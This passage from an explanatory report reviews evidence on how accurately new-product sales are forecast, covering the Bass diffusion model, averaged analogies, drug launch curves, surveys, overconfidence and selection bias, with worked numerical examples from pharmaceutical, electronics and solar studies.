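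A revised forecast should start from the latest figure, because in a random walk a surprise is permanent. A forecaster who expects the cost to return to the old trend line will keep making the same mistake. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* compares its own forecasts with about 570 cost projections from climate researchers' models. More than 85% of the solar projections were higher than its median forecast. Many of the models started from outdated solar costs, and correcting the starting point removed most of the difference. Older data are still useful for estimating the trend, since errors in the hindcasts kept falling with longer records.

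Payers can often use real sales data earlier than they do. In the Dutch study, 19 of the 38 drugs with official assessments were already being sold, for another use or through a special access scheme, when the authorities published the assessment. Linnér and colleagues advise updating a forecast as close as possible to the decision that depends on it. They saw no value in forecasting Stockholm's drug spending more than two years ahead.

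Some events, such as the arrival of a rival product, call for revising a forecast before the next scheduled revision. The Dutch forecast for hepatitis C drugs was far too high. In *Accuracy of budget impact estimations and impact on patient access*, Geenen, Boersma and colleagues (2019) attribute this partly to forecasters not properly accounting for rival drugs and the timing of official decisions. Sovaldi, the first of the drugs, was forecast to sell €281 million but sold €129 million as newer drugs took over. The authorities expected two of the newer treatments to take 35% of the market each, but one took between 40% and 60% and the other less than 10%.

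But a year of sales doesn't always correct the error. Stockholm's forecasters underestimated spending on the new hepatitis C drugs in both the first and second years, because Swedish policy on serious contagious diseases allowed very rapid uptake. The accuracy of their forecasts showed no trend over the decade.

Revising a forecast also depends on the new figures measuring the same thing as the old ones. Farmer and Lafond had this problem with television sets, which improved so much that the fall in price understates the progress. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes a similar problem for AI, where a new version of a benchmark can change the scale of the scores. A forecaster who extends a trend across such a change may mistake the new scale for faster or slower progress.

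## Which forecasting methods did better

A forecaster with no sales record to extend can ask managers, ask potential buyers, or study how earlier products sold. Researchers have proposed many variations on each approach but tested few of them on real launches. The best-supported finding is that averaging the sales curves of several earlier products gives a better forecast than copying the curve of the product that looks most similar, though the average error in the main test was still about 50%.

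Even that figure leaves out part of the problem. A year-by-year forecast needs estimates of both how many people will eventually buy the product and how quickly they will buy it. Researchers have mostly tested the estimates of speed and treated the eventual number of buyers as known.

### Managers' judgement

Managers' judgement is the most common way to forecast sales of a new product, according to surveys of companies. Sometimes the people responsible for the product simply meet and agree on a number. A group has more information than one person, but a senior manager can dominate the discussion, and others may not want to disagree.

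Some companies use the Delphi method to avoid this. Managers forecast anonymously, read a summary of everyone's forecasts and reasons, and revise their own. In Kahn's 2002 survey, companies used it for 8% of their new-product forecasts. Others set up a prediction market, in which managers trade contracts that pay out according to the result. A contract might pay $1 for each percentage point of market share the product has after a year, so a price of $12 means the traders as a group expect a 12% share. Prediction markets have forecast sales well in some companies, but traders in a market on sales ten years ahead would have to wait ten years to be paid.

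In their 2014 review of pre-launch forecasting, Goodwin and colleagues knew of no study that had tested managers' year-by-year forecasts for new products. They expected such forecasts to be unreliable, because in experiments people struggle to extend even a straight-line trend and can't accurately forecast exponential growth. Drug companies and stock analysts probably relied partly on judgement too, but the researchers who scored their forecasts mostly didn't know how they were made, so the scores are weak evidence of how well judgement works.

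Asking several people helps. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that five to 20 experts are enough, and that the limited evidence favoured the median of their forecasts over the mean.

### Surveys of buyers

In an intentions survey, a company describes the product and asks people how likely they are to buy it. Many people who say they will buy never do, so the forecaster weights each answer by how often people who gave it about similar products went on to buy them. In an example from Goodwin and colleagues, the weight is 0.96 for the most confident answer and 0.36 for the next. Suppose 10% of people choose the first answer, 20% choose the second, and the rest are unlikely to buy. The forecast is then 0.10 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.36, or about 17% of the market, compared with 30% if the company took both answers at face value.

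The weights come from earlier products, so they are least reliable for a product with no close predecessor. People also find it hard to judge something they have never seen, and many will decide only after hearing from others who have bought it. A survey can also change what it measures, because people who have predicted they will buy something are more likely to buy it.

Most surveys ask about a single period, such as the next 12 months, so they don't show how demand would change from year to year. Van Ittersum and Feinberg (2010) asked students how likely they were to have bought a phone with satellite navigation by each of several dates. This worked better than asking how many months they would wait. But the test used one product, students at one university and eight data points, and the model forecast no more than 24 months ahead.

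Instead of asking people about one product, companies can also use conjoint analysis, in which people compare products with different combinations of features and prices. A statistical model estimates how much each feature matters to them, and a choice model then turns each product's total score into the share of people who would choose it. Suppose the new product scores 1.0, an existing rival scores 1.5 and buying nothing scores 0. In the standard version, each option's share is proportional to e raised to its score, which gives 2.72, 4.48 and 1. The new product's share is 2.72 ÷ 8.20, or 33%.

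The standard version assumes that a new product takes customers from all its rivals in proportion to their market share, but a new sports car, for example, mostly takes customers from other sports cars. More elaborate versions correct for this, but none avoids the problem that people's attitudes to an unfamiliar product may change once they have seen others use it.

Choice models are most useful when the new product improves on an existing one, because buyers then know what they are comparing. Lee and colleagues (2006) used one to forecast sales of LCD televisions in South Korea. They forecast total sales of large-screen televisions from 22 quarters of data and estimated future LCD prices from an earlier product. They then multiplied total sales by the model's predicted share of people who would choose LCD at those prices. Goodwin and colleagues found that researchers had checked forecasts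 of this kind against only a few periods of actual sales, or none.

The largest set of checks comes from packaged groceries. Research firms sell models that estimate how many shoppers will try a product and how many will buy it again, and by 1987 these firms had compared forecasts with results more than 1,500 times. The comparisons looked impressive, but Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that the firms had checked their own products.

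### The Bass model

Surveys give an eventual number of buyers more easily than a yearly pattern. For the pattern, forecasters usually turn to a diffusion model, and the best known is the one that Frank Bass published in 1969:

new buyers per year = (p + q × Y ÷ m) × (m − Y)

Y is the number of people who have bought the product so far. The forecaster has to supply the other three quantities:

- **m**, the market size, is the number of people who will eventually buy.
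- **p**, the coefficient of innovation, is the yearly rate at which people buy without being influenced by earlier buyers, for example after seeing an advertisement.
- **q**, the coefficient of imitation, measures the influence of earlier buyers. It adds more to the rate as the share who have already bought, Y ÷ m, rises.

The last bracket, m − Y, is the number of people who haven't bought yet. Sales climb at first because each new buyer influences others, and later fall because few potential buyers are left.

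With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the equation gives the highest sales when the share of the market that has bought reaches (q − p) ÷ 2q, or 46%. At that point the first bracket is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.46, or 0.205, and 54% of the market is left. Multiplying the two gives peak sales of about 11% of m a year. Sales peak after ln(q ÷ p) ÷ (p + q) = 2.54 ÷ 0.41, or 6.2 years.

If q is 0.5 instead, the peak comes after 5.3 years and sales reach 14% of m a year. The table shows sales in selected years as a share of m.

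| Year after launch | q = 0.38 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| 7 | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 5.0% |

The two products have almost the same sales in the first year, but by the fifth year the second sells 36% more. If a company built its factory for the first curve and sales followed the second, it would be short of stock in year five and have too much capacity in year ten.

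An error in m is simpler and often worse. Sales in the equation are proportional to m, so a forecaster who expects 10 million buyers when there are only 5 million will predict exactly double the actual sales every year, though the timing of the peak will still be right.

Early sales don't easily reveal this mistake. With m at 10 million, p at 0.03 and q at 0.38, sales are about 360,000 in the first year and 490,000 in the second. With m at 5 million and p at 0.06, they are about 350,000 and 460,000. The smaller market starts almost as fast because a larger share of its potential buyers buy early. By year five, sales are 980,000 in the larger market and 630,000 in the smaller one.

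The curve also has only one hump. Goodwin and colleagues cite research showing that sales of really new household durables took an average of ten years to take off, and that many products slumped for several years after their first boom. The basic Bass model can't reproduce either pattern.

### The electronics test

Before launch, forecasters usually take p and q from analogies and estimate m in some other way. The classic case is satellite television in the United States. Managers had to decide whether subscriptions would grow like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. They chose cable, and Bass and his colleagues used its p and q to forecast subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. Bass and his colleagues reported promising results but had only five observations.

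Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, ran a much larger test using American sales data:

1. They chose 21 products launched after 1995, including digital cameras, smartphones and DVD players, as the ones to forecast.
2. They fitted the Bass model to 23 older products, such as video recorders and fax machines, using only sales up to 1995.
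3. They forecast each new product's yearly sales with p and q values taken from the older products in several different ways.
4. They compared the forecasts with 210 yearly sales figures. Early sales are often tiny, which inflates ordinary percentage errors, so they measured each product's average miss as a percentage of its average yearly sales.

| Source of p and q | Average error | Average error without personal video recorders |
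|---|---|---|
| Published averages for electronics (Lilien and colleagues) | 103.1% | 89.7% |
| Published averages for electronics (Jiang and colleagues) | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| One older product, picked at random | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| The most similar older product | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| The three most similar | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| The five most similar | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| All 23 older products | 53.3% | 50.5% |
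| Regression on product features | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| *Best single older product, chosen in hindsight* | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| *The new product's own sales* | 13.7% | 14.0% |

The last two rows show how much error would remain if the forecaster had information that nobody has before launch. Even a Bass curve fitted to the product's own sales missed by 14%, because real sales don't follow the curve exactly. Personal video recorders have their own column because several methods missed them by more than 100%, which distorts the averages.

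The researchers scored similarity on 13 features, such as whether a product was portable and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy it. Choosing the most similar product as the single analogy gave no statistically significant improvement over choosing one at random (p = 0.33). Averaging several analogies helped much more. When the researchers averaged randomly chosen analogies, the error fell quickly as they added the first few and hardly at all after five or six.

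An average of several analogies can beat the best single one. For smartphones, every forecast based on a single older product had an error of at least 45%, but averaging the three most similar products gave an error of 29%. One product's curve reflects its own circumstances, such as a recession or a price war, and averaging removes some of their effect.

Part of the remaining error came from a change that nobody could have measured in 1995. The newer products had higher values of q, perhaps because the internet spread word of mouth faster or because prices fell more quickly. Goodwin and colleagues estimate the increase at 0.485, but that figure is for a product with no years of data. For a product with ten years of data, their equation implies an increase of about 0.28. The regression method's forecasts of q were too low by an average of 0.26, more than twice the change from 0.38 to 0.5 in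 the worked example. The published averages probably did poorly partly because they came from still older products.

Real forecasts would have had larger errors than the table suggests. The researchers took the market size, m, from the new products' own later sales, so none of the error comes from misjudging it. They also dropped older products with fewer than five years of sales, which removes quick failures. They compare their 50% error with an average of 49% for new consumer products in Tull's 1967 study, and with the roughly 60% that Kahn's survey implies for new-to-the-world products. But the companies in those studies had to guess the market size, so the comparison favours the analogies.

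### Ratios, triangles and drug launch curves

Forecasters can also use earlier products without fitting the Bass model. Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, forecast how many people will have tried a product by the end of its first year. They took 12 earlier launches, including biscuits, spreads and prescription drugs, and calculated what share of its first-year triers each had gained by each week. The average was 31% by week 13 and 62% by week 26. If 15% of the target market has tried a new product by week 26, the forecast for the year is 15 ÷ 0.62, or 24%.

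They then tested these ratios on 34 other new drugs, using doctors' first prescriptions. The table gives the average error in the year-end forecast.

| Method | Forecast made at week 13 | Forecast made at week 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 41% | 25% |
| Best statistical model | 28% | 15% |
| Ratios from earlier launches | 26% | 13% |

The ratios slightly beat a statistical model that Wright and Stern refitted to each drug. The 43% cut in error reported in their abstract is for the average over the remaining weeks of the year. For the year-end figure, the cut at week 13 was 8%. The result is still useful, because a manager can apply the ratios with simple arithmetic. But the method needs three months of sales, so it can't help before launch. The Dutch model that refits its forecasts monthly also needs three months of sales for most of its accuracy.

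In *Forecasting new product life cycle curves*, Hu, Acimovic and colleagues (2019) tested pre-launch forecasts on data from the computer maker Dell, covering orders for just over four million units of 170 products. They fitted several kinds of curve to each product's sales, grouped products with similar curves, and forecast each new product's sales from the typical curve of its group. Simple triangles and trapezoids gave the best forecasts. A triangle needs only three numbers: how long the product will sell, when sales will peak and how high the peak will be. A triangle suits computers because a newer model usually arrives before sales level off.

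The researchers' forecasts had an average error 2% to 3% below that of Dell's own. Kellogg Insight's *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product* (2017) had reported an improvement of about 9% from an earlier version of the study with 133 products, so the advantage shrank before publication. It also says the researchers scaled their curves using information a company would have, including its estimate of total demand. If Dell's forecasts used the same estimates, any error in them would have made both sets of forecasts less accurate, which may be why a better curve helped so little.

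Drug forecasters often estimate peak sales first and then assume a standard launch curve up to that peak. For years the usual assumption came from Bauer and Fischer (2000), who studied 36 heart drugs launched in the 1980s and found that pioneers took about eight years to peak and followers three to four. *Drug launch curves in the modern era* (Robey and David, 2016) repeated the exercise with 61 drugs of all kinds that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2002. The median drug took about six years to peak, with no statistically significant difference between pioneers and followers.

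With every drug put on a six-year scale, the median drug sold 11% of its peak in the first year, 31% in the second, 58% in the third, 76% in the fourth and 89% in the fifth. A company expecting a peak of $500 million would therefore forecast $55 million for the first year. The middle half of the drugs sold 5% to 21% of their peak that year, which would be $25 million to $105 million for that company.

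The time to peak sales also varied widely, from four to nine years for the middle half. With only 25 pioneers and 36 followers, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a year or two. Robey and David also left out nine drugs whose sales peaked in their first year or in the last year of the data, so their curve describes launches that followed a fairly normal course.

### Tests of several methods on the same products

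Goodwin and colleagues compared different ways of choosing analogies, but always with the Bass model. Few researchers have compared different kinds of method on the same products, and most of them chose products that were already on sale. The Bass model did badly in their tests.

Armstrong and colleagues report that Rao (1987) compared six diffusion models with five ways of extending past sales for dishwashers, room air conditioners, clothes dryers and colour televisions. Extending sales in a straight line gave an average error of 18.5% over one to three years, while the diffusion models' errors ranged from 42.9% to 81.0%. Rao made all the forecasts from one starting point, so a single unusual period could explain the result.

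*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compares five models of how many households install solar panels. Each model used 33 quarters of data to forecast the next five. The average error was 47.2% for the Bass model and 15.6% for the best model, in which households weigh the benefit of buying now against waiting. A choice model in which households don't look ahead had an error of 43.4%, so most of the improvement came from the assumptions about how households choose, rather than from modeling their choices at all. The Bass model was also at a disadvantage because sales were still early and hadn't yet formed the S-shape it needs.

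In *Bayesian Ensembles of Exponentially Smoothed Life-Cycle Forecasts*, Guo, Lichtendahl and Grushka-Cockayne (2024) extend the averaging of analogies. They fit a separate curve to the completed sales history of each comparable product and give all the curves equal weight before launch. As sales arrive, the curves that match them best gain weight.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, tested this method against four others on weekly sales of 86 Intel processors. (The "diffusion models" in the title are a type of generative AI, unrelated to the Bass model.) For forecasts one to eight weeks ahead, the Bass model's average error was 1.8 times the averaging method's. The error of Zhou and colleagues' own AI method was 15% lower than the averaging method's. The five methods ranked in the same order when forecasting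 daily "likes" for open AI models on the Hugging Face website. The forecasts extended at most 16 weeks ahead for processors and five days ahead for AI models. Researchers also tend to find that their own method wins when they test it against others.

### Products with no obvious analogy

All the methods that draw on past sales need a comparable product. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) tried to do without one in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*. In 2022 they asked Americans to rate 65 consumer technologies on qualities such as usefulness, ease of use and fun. They then used the ratings and the number of years since launch to predict what percentage of people owned each one. The model used no ownership figures for the product it was predicting.

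Predictions based only on a product's age missed by an average of 14.4 percentage points. Adding people's ratings reduced the error to 12.0 points, and using ratings from two AI language models instead reduced it to between 7.1 and 7.5. But the AI models rated the products in 2026, when they already had information about which of the 65 had caught on. The researchers checked for signs that this had influenced the ratings and found none, but they couldn't run the check on the 65 products themselves.

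The ratings did not help predict how ownership changed from 2022 to 2025. The products had also been on sale for years, so this didn't test forecasting before launch. Vartanova and colleagues have published predictions of 2027 ownership for 11 recent products, which will provide a better test. For one humanoid home robot, predicted ownership is 1.0% using one AI model's ratings and 0.4% using the other's.

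### What the 2014 review established

Goodwin and colleagues concluded that no single method can produce a good pre-launch forecast. Surveys can help to estimate the size of the market, analogies can supply the shape of the curve, and managers can contribute what they know about the particular launch. They recommended basing the forecast on a formal model, such as a diffusion model, and keeping unaided judgement out of the year-by-year figures. They did so largely because people are bad at forecasting curves, as they had little direct evidence that diffusion models forecast better. The Bass model, a type of diffusion model, has since done poorly in several comparisons, so the case for using some formal model is now stronger than the case for using the Bass model in particular.

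They also judged that the evidence favours using several analogies rather than one. But they doubted that analogies work for radical innovations, because the chance of finding an earlier product with a similar pattern may be so low that the method is "inadvisable". The strongest result in this literature therefore applies least to radical innovations, which are the hardest products to forecast.

Combining methods is promising but has had little testing. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study of mail-order women's clothing in which expert opinion and buyers' intentions together forecast sales better than either did alone. Tseng and colleagues (2012) combined conjoint analysis, the Delphi method, scenarios and a diffusion model to forecast Taiwan's television market ten years ahead. Goodwin and colleagues found that researchers usually present one such combination, apply it to a single product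 and praise the result. They also describe an elaborate model of demand for a brand of golf club. Its developers tested the model on three data points, apparently without comparing it with any other method.

Few studies forecast anything but a single number. Among the exceptions, Guo and colleagues forecast a full range of outcomes and Zhou and colleagues scored such ranges for all five of their methods, but on products that had many similar predecessors or competitors. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the forecaster give a range for each input, such as market size and price, and that a computer draw thousands of random combinations to produce a range for sales. The result is only as good as the input ranges, as the Irish drug researchers found. Goodwin and colleagues warn that realistic ranges for new products would probably be extremely wide, and that managers might dismiss them as uninformative.

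## Why forecasts run too high or too low

Some forecasts for new drugs and new technologies have been too high and others too low, and no single cause would explain both errors. Researchers have proposed several causes, and each has different implications for which forecasts should miss and whether the error should grow or shrink over time. The data can therefore provide evidence against some of these causes, but they rarely show how much each of the others contributes.

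### Incentives

A company that wants money from investors gains from a high forecast. Kossmeier and colleagues suggest that this incentive affects even the forecasts drug companies submit to payers, because a listed company has to keep them consistent with what it tells shareholders. Payers' rules can also encourage high forecasts. In South Korea, the national insurer can negotiate a price cut of up to 10% if a drug's sales volume exceeds the agreed annual figure by 30% or more, according to *Pricing and Reimbursement Pathways of New Orphan Drugs in South Korea*. A company that persuades the insurer to increase the agreed figure from 100,000 packs to 150,000 moves the threshold for a cut from 130,000 to 195,000.

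Other incentives push forecasts down. A company applying for reimbursement has a reason to forecast modest sales, because a payer that expects a huge bill may restrict the drug, as American insurers did with the PCSK9 inhibitors. Despite this incentive, the typical Austrian forecast was a third too high.

Forecasters with nothing to sell also overestimate, as the Dutch health care institute did for hepatitis C drugs. Kossmeier and colleagues cite a Brazilian cost estimate for the arthritis drug adalimumab as further evidence that the problem goes beyond companies' submissions. That estimate was 463% too high, a forecast ratio of 5.6.

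### Overconfidence

Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, asked 6,594 American firms, mostly very small, to predict their revenue through one payments platform over the next three months. The forecasts were collected between 2019 and 2024, and most firms could earn at least $25 for coming within 10% of the actual figure. The researchers checked 18,060 forecasts against the platform's records.

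Owners' revenue forecasts were 16.3% too high on average, and the average was too high in all ten rounds of the survey. Bloom and colleagues divide each miss by the average of forecast and actual revenue, so 16.3% corresponds to a forecast ratio of about 1.18. Only 18% of forecasts came within 10%, though in one round owners put their chance of doing so at 63% on average. Owners would have done slightly better by forecasting the same revenue as last quarter.

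The owners were also too sure of their forecasts. They gave lowest, middle and highest scenarios with a probability for each, and actual revenue fell outside the range from lowest to highest 39% of the time. The variance their scenarios implied was a little under half the true variance, so their ranges would have had to be about 1.4 times as wide to be realistic. Bloom and colleagues also report that the implied standard deviation was about 50% too low, which would make the variance a quarter of the true one, so the two figures conflict.

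The highest rewards, of up to $400, cut the average optimistic bias by about three-quarters, which suggests that some owners knew they were being optimistic or hadn't thought hard about the answer. But higher rewards had no significant effect on the average squared error, because the shared bias made up only 3.3% of it (0.163² ÷ 0.812). Most of the error differed from firm to firm. Among the 457 firms that made at least eight forecasts, a tenth made forecasts that were on average at least 37% too low, and a tenth made forecasts that were on average at least 51% too high.

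Asking owners to look up their recent revenue before forecasting cut the squared error by just under 15%, but the benefit disappeared by the next round. Forecasting practice and thinking through scenarios had no measurable effect.

These firms were predicting the next quarter of an existing business, which should be much easier than predicting a launch. Even so, their errors had a standard deviation of 0.89 on a scale that approximates the log of the forecast ratio for misses of up to about threefold. That is similar to the spread of 0.9 in Deloitte's sample of drug launches. But the median firm had two employees, and larger firms in the survey made more accurate forecasts, although they were no less optimistic on average.

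Markovitch, Steckel and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Reasons for New Product Failure*, tested overconfidence on new products, but only in a simulation in which 330 business students in India each ran a virtual paint company. They labelled students overconfident if they predicted a finish in the top fifth and ended in the bottom fifth. These students' new products sold 32% less than forecast on average, compared with 22% less for everyone else. Overconfident students also charged 11% more, and the difference in shortfalls was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for price. Overconfidence had no significant effect on the absolute size of the errors.

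The definition of overconfidence weakens this result. A company that can't sell its stock is likely to finish near the bottom, so the student may have been classed as overconfident because the launch failed, rather than the launch failing because the student was overconfident.

### Slower uptake than assumed

Doctors may be slow to prescribe an unfamiliar drug, and payers may encourage them to wait. Kossmeier and colleagues suggest that some drugs reach their forecast sales, but later than the company expected.

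If delay were the only problem, the forecast ratio would fall over time. Suppose a company expects a drug's sales to rise steadily and forecasts 1, 3 and 5 million packs for the first three years. If sales follow the same path but start six months late, the drug will sell 0.25, 2 and 4 million packs in those years. The ratio falls from 4 in the first year to 1.5 and then 1.25.

In Austria the median ratio rose instead, from 1.18 in the first year to 1.34 in the third. The rise was small but statistically significant when Kossmeier and colleagues compared each drug with itself across the three years (p = 0.006). The overestimates in Wales also grew. A company that misjudged only the size of the market would be wrong by the same factor every year, so a rising ratio suggests that companies also expected sales to grow faster than they did. Kossmeier and colleagues suggest two reasons: patients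 may take a drug less regularly in ordinary life than in trials, and a heavily promoted drug may not live up to expectations.

L.E.K. Consulting's *Launch Monitor Lessons Learned* reports that a drug's early sales strongly predict its peak sales, which suggests that slow starters don't usually catch up. Delay probably matters more for first-year forecasts, such as those Ahlawat and colleagues checked, than for forecasts of peak sales.

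Payers' restrictions don't explain the Austrian bias either. Companies there submit forecasts before they know the terms of reimbursement, and any changes to the terms usually make them stricter. That should make forecasts too high for restricted drugs in particular, but the forecast ratios for restricted and unrestricted drugs had almost the same distribution (p = 0.93).

### Selection

Forecasts that are unbiased overall can still look too high if companies use them to choose which products to launch. Suppose a company has nine candidate products. Three would sell $50 million, three $100 million and three $200 million. In each set of three, one forecast is half the true figure, one is correct and one is double. The table shows the forecasts in millions of dollars.

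| True sales | Forecast too low | Correct forecast | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | **200** |
| 200 | 100 | **200** | **400** |

The median forecast ratio for all nine products is 1. If the company launches only those with forecasts of at least $200 million (in bold), the ratios are 2, 1 and 2, and the median is 2. The median rises even though nobody exaggerated, because the company kept two forecasts that happened to be too high and dropped every forecast that was too low.

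With a cut-off of $100 million, the company would launch six products, with a median ratio of 1.5. A stricter cut-off therefore increases the bias, but it also selects products that sell more. The three launched at the $200 million cut-off sell $167 million on average, compared with $117 million for all nine. The three products with the lowest forecasts have a median ratio of 0.5, so they would look like surprise successes if another company launched them.

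In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved that this kind of bias arises under very general conditions whenever uncertain forecasts influence which projects go ahead. They were answering the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, who had argued that persistent cost overruns and demand shortfalls in transport projects must come from deliberate misrepresentation. In simulations based on 461 proposed Swedish road and rail projects, they added unbiased errors to the costs and benefits and kept the 100 projects that looked best. The estimated benefits of the chosen projects were about 15% too high with errors of 30%, and about 30% too high with errors of 50%. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that promoters sometimes deceive, but argue that a bias among completed projects doesn't prove it.

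Picking the option with the highest estimate produces a larger upward bias when the options are closer in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculate this bias for a choice among three options. If the options are equally good, the chosen option's estimate will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the forecast error. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average is 0.54, and if they are three apart, it is 0.07.

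If a company picks the drug with the highest forecast from three equally good ones, that forecast will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With the Austrian spread of 1.2, that is 1.02 on the log scale, a forecast ratio of about 2.8, which is more than enough to account for the bias in any of the drug studies. The real effect is probably smaller, because companies choose which drugs to develop years before launch and then make new forecasts, which removes some of the original error.

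A forecaster can correct for selection by moving extreme forecasts towards the typical forecast. If true sales vary between products as much as the forecast errors do, the correction halves the distance to the typical forecast on a log scale, so a forecast of four times the typical one should come down to twice the typical one.

But selection can't be the only cause. Every drug in the Austrian data had passed its company's selection process, yet the typical forecast was almost right for follow-on drugs and too low for the group that includes cancer medicines.

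### A test on expected blockbusters

If selection matters, the drugs with the highest forecasts should disappoint most often. The five-year review of major launches by EP Vantage, the editorial team of the forecasting firm EvaluatePharma, fits this pattern. It covered drugs that analysts had expected to sell at least $1 billion a year, or nearly that much. EP Vantage, however, blamed the misses on changes in treatment, reimbursement problems, safety concerns and competition.

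Fierce Biotech lists the ten worst disappointments from the review. The original forecasts were between 2.5 and 23 times the later figures, with a median of about 3.6, though some of the later figures were revised forecasts, not sales. Relistor, the worst, had sales of $37 million against a forecast of $865 million. EP Vantage chose these ten because they had failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often high forecasts are wrong.

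A fairer test starts from a list made before launch. Fierce Pharma's *Rose-colored glasses off for many of 2012's new drugs, report shows* describes such a test. When EP Vantage checked in 2013, analysts had cut their forecasts for four of the five biggest biotech launches of 2012. Forecast 2016 sales of Novartis's meningitis vaccine Bexsero, for example, had fallen by almost a third to $675 million.

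Two checks by Cortellis, a drug-industry database, look more favourable. BioWorld reported that four of the five expected blockbusters Cortellis highlighted in January 2013 were still on course a year later. Cortellis also reviewed 12 drugs due in 2018 that analysts had expected to reach $1 billion by 2022. All 12 had entered the market, according to BioWorld, and all but two of those with current forecasts were still on course. This test is easier to pass, because a forecast could drop from $3 billion to $1.5 billion and still count as a success. None of these checks used actual sales, and together they cover only 22 products, so they offer weak support for selection.

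Lists of expected winners also leave out successes. EP Vantage's *Absence of Blockbuster Drug Launches in 2014 Puts R&D Productivity at Risk* named three launches, Anoro Ellipta, Brintellix and apremilast, that were expected to become blockbusters by 2018. It added that two cancer antibodies from Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb could change that outlook if they arrived that year. Both launched in 2014, as Keytruda and Opdivo. According to Fierce Pharma's *How can new launches mimic Keytruda, Harvoni and Opdivo?*, they and the hepatitis C drug Harvoni were the most successful launches of that year.

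### Growth that compounds

Forecasts often run low because people extend growth in a straight line when it is compounding. Suppose a product sells 100,000 units in its first year and 150,000 in its second, and sales keep growing by 50% a year. A forecaster who adds 50,000 units a year will predict 200,000 for the third year, close to the actual 225,000. For the seventh year, the forecast will be 400,000, about 35% of actual sales of 1.14 million. For the tenth year, it will be about 14% of actual sales.

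The International Energy Agency's solar projections were flawed because they treated the amount of solar power installed each year as constant, which makes total capacity grow in a straight line. Bloom and colleagues found weak signs of a similar error in small firms. Those that had recently grown faster overestimated their next quarter by slightly less, as though owners hadn't fully allowed for their firms' growth.

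Assuming that growth will compound is no safer. Telecom companies that believed internet traffic was growing ninefold a year assumed this, and their forecasts were far too high. Growth also slows eventually, and a few years of sales rarely show when it will.

### New uses and larger markets

When regulators approve a drug for further diseases, its sales can far exceed a forecast that was right about the first one.

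Ansell's *Don't underestimate the potential of new products* reviews the 23 drugs that first went on sale in 2004, which the trade publication Scrip had called a "particularly poor year" for quality as well as quantity. Ten became blockbusters. Scrip had picked out five drugs as important or likely to sell well, of which four became blockbusters and one failed. Two of the other six blockbusters, Afinitor and Sensipar, took nine years to reach $1 billion. Afinitor's active ingredient was first used to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs and only later became a cancer treatment. Ansell, a consultant who argues that the industry is too pessimistic, acknowledges that 2004 was an exceptional year.

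Studies of forecast accuracy tend to miss drugs that gain new uses after launch. Lamrock and colleagues excluded 37 Irish assessments because the drugs had several uses, the most common reason for exclusion. Studies that cover only the first few years of sales also miss these later uses. But added uses can't explain why so many drugs beat their forecasts in the launch year, before companies have had time to add any.

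A product can also bring in customers who weren't in the market before. Forecasters often start from the number of people who already buy something similar or receive treatment. That was too low a starting point for mobile phones once they became cheap, and for GLP-1 drugs, because few people had sought treatment when obesity drugs were weak. Growing sales of solar panels also helped lower their price, which attracted more buyers. But it's hard to tell in advance which products will bring in new customers. The companies that backed picture telephones also expected to create a market, but hardly anyone bought one.

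### Saturated and fast-changing markets

The Austrian data offer the best chance to compare these upward and downward pressures. Forecasts were better in dynamic markets, where rivals may arrive at any time, than in saturated markets, with median ratios of 0.98 and 2.15 respectively (p = 0.002). Kossmeier and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they write that the reason is "not clear".

One possible explanation is that a new drug in a saturated market has to win patients from treatments that doctors already trust, and if forecasters overestimate how many will switch, nothing offsets the error. In a dynamic market, new uses and a growing number of treated patients could offset the same error. The low ratios for cancer drugs, which often gain new uses, fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it.

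Companies in dynamic markets overestimated and underestimated sales in balance, but they weren't much better at forecasting individual drugs than companies in saturated markets. They missed by more than a factor of two for 52.8% of drugs, compared with 63.3% in saturated markets. Fitting a lognormal to each group gives spreads of about 1.1 and 1.2, respectively.

The grouping is also crude, because Kossmeier and colleagues classed whole disease areas as either saturated or dynamic, and counted heart drugs as dynamic. Of the 30 drugs in saturated markets, 19 were for respiratory or blood conditions, with medians of 2.69 and 2.14, so the contrast may have more to do with those two areas than with saturation. The differences between individual disease areas were not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

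### When each direction is likelier

A forecast is more likely to be too high when someone picked the product because of that forecast, especially from a long list of similar candidates. Products on lists of "most anticipated" launches are picked this way. Overestimates are also more likely when a product has to replace something buyers are satisfied with, when an insurer or other payer can limit its use, or when the forecaster assumes very fast growth will continue for several years.

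A forecast is more likely to be too low when the market is already growing quickly, prices are falling, and the forecaster assumes that yearly sales will level off. The error is then larger for years further ahead. A forecast is also more likely to be too low when it covers only one of a product's possible uses, or counts only people who already buy something similar. Products that few people expected much from are also more likely to beat their forecasts, if they reach the market.

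Many new products meet conditions for both overestimates and underestimates. A heavily publicised product in a fast-growing market has probably attracted attention partly because of inflated forecasts, yet forecasters may still underestimate how far the market will grow. None of these studies shows which effect is usually larger.

Correcting the Austrian drug forecasts for bias would help more in saturated markets than overall. Dividing every forecast by the median ratio of 1.33 would remove only about 5% of the squared error on the log scale, while dividing the forecasts for saturated markets by 2.15 would remove about 30% of theirs.

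## How forecasts of AI have done so far

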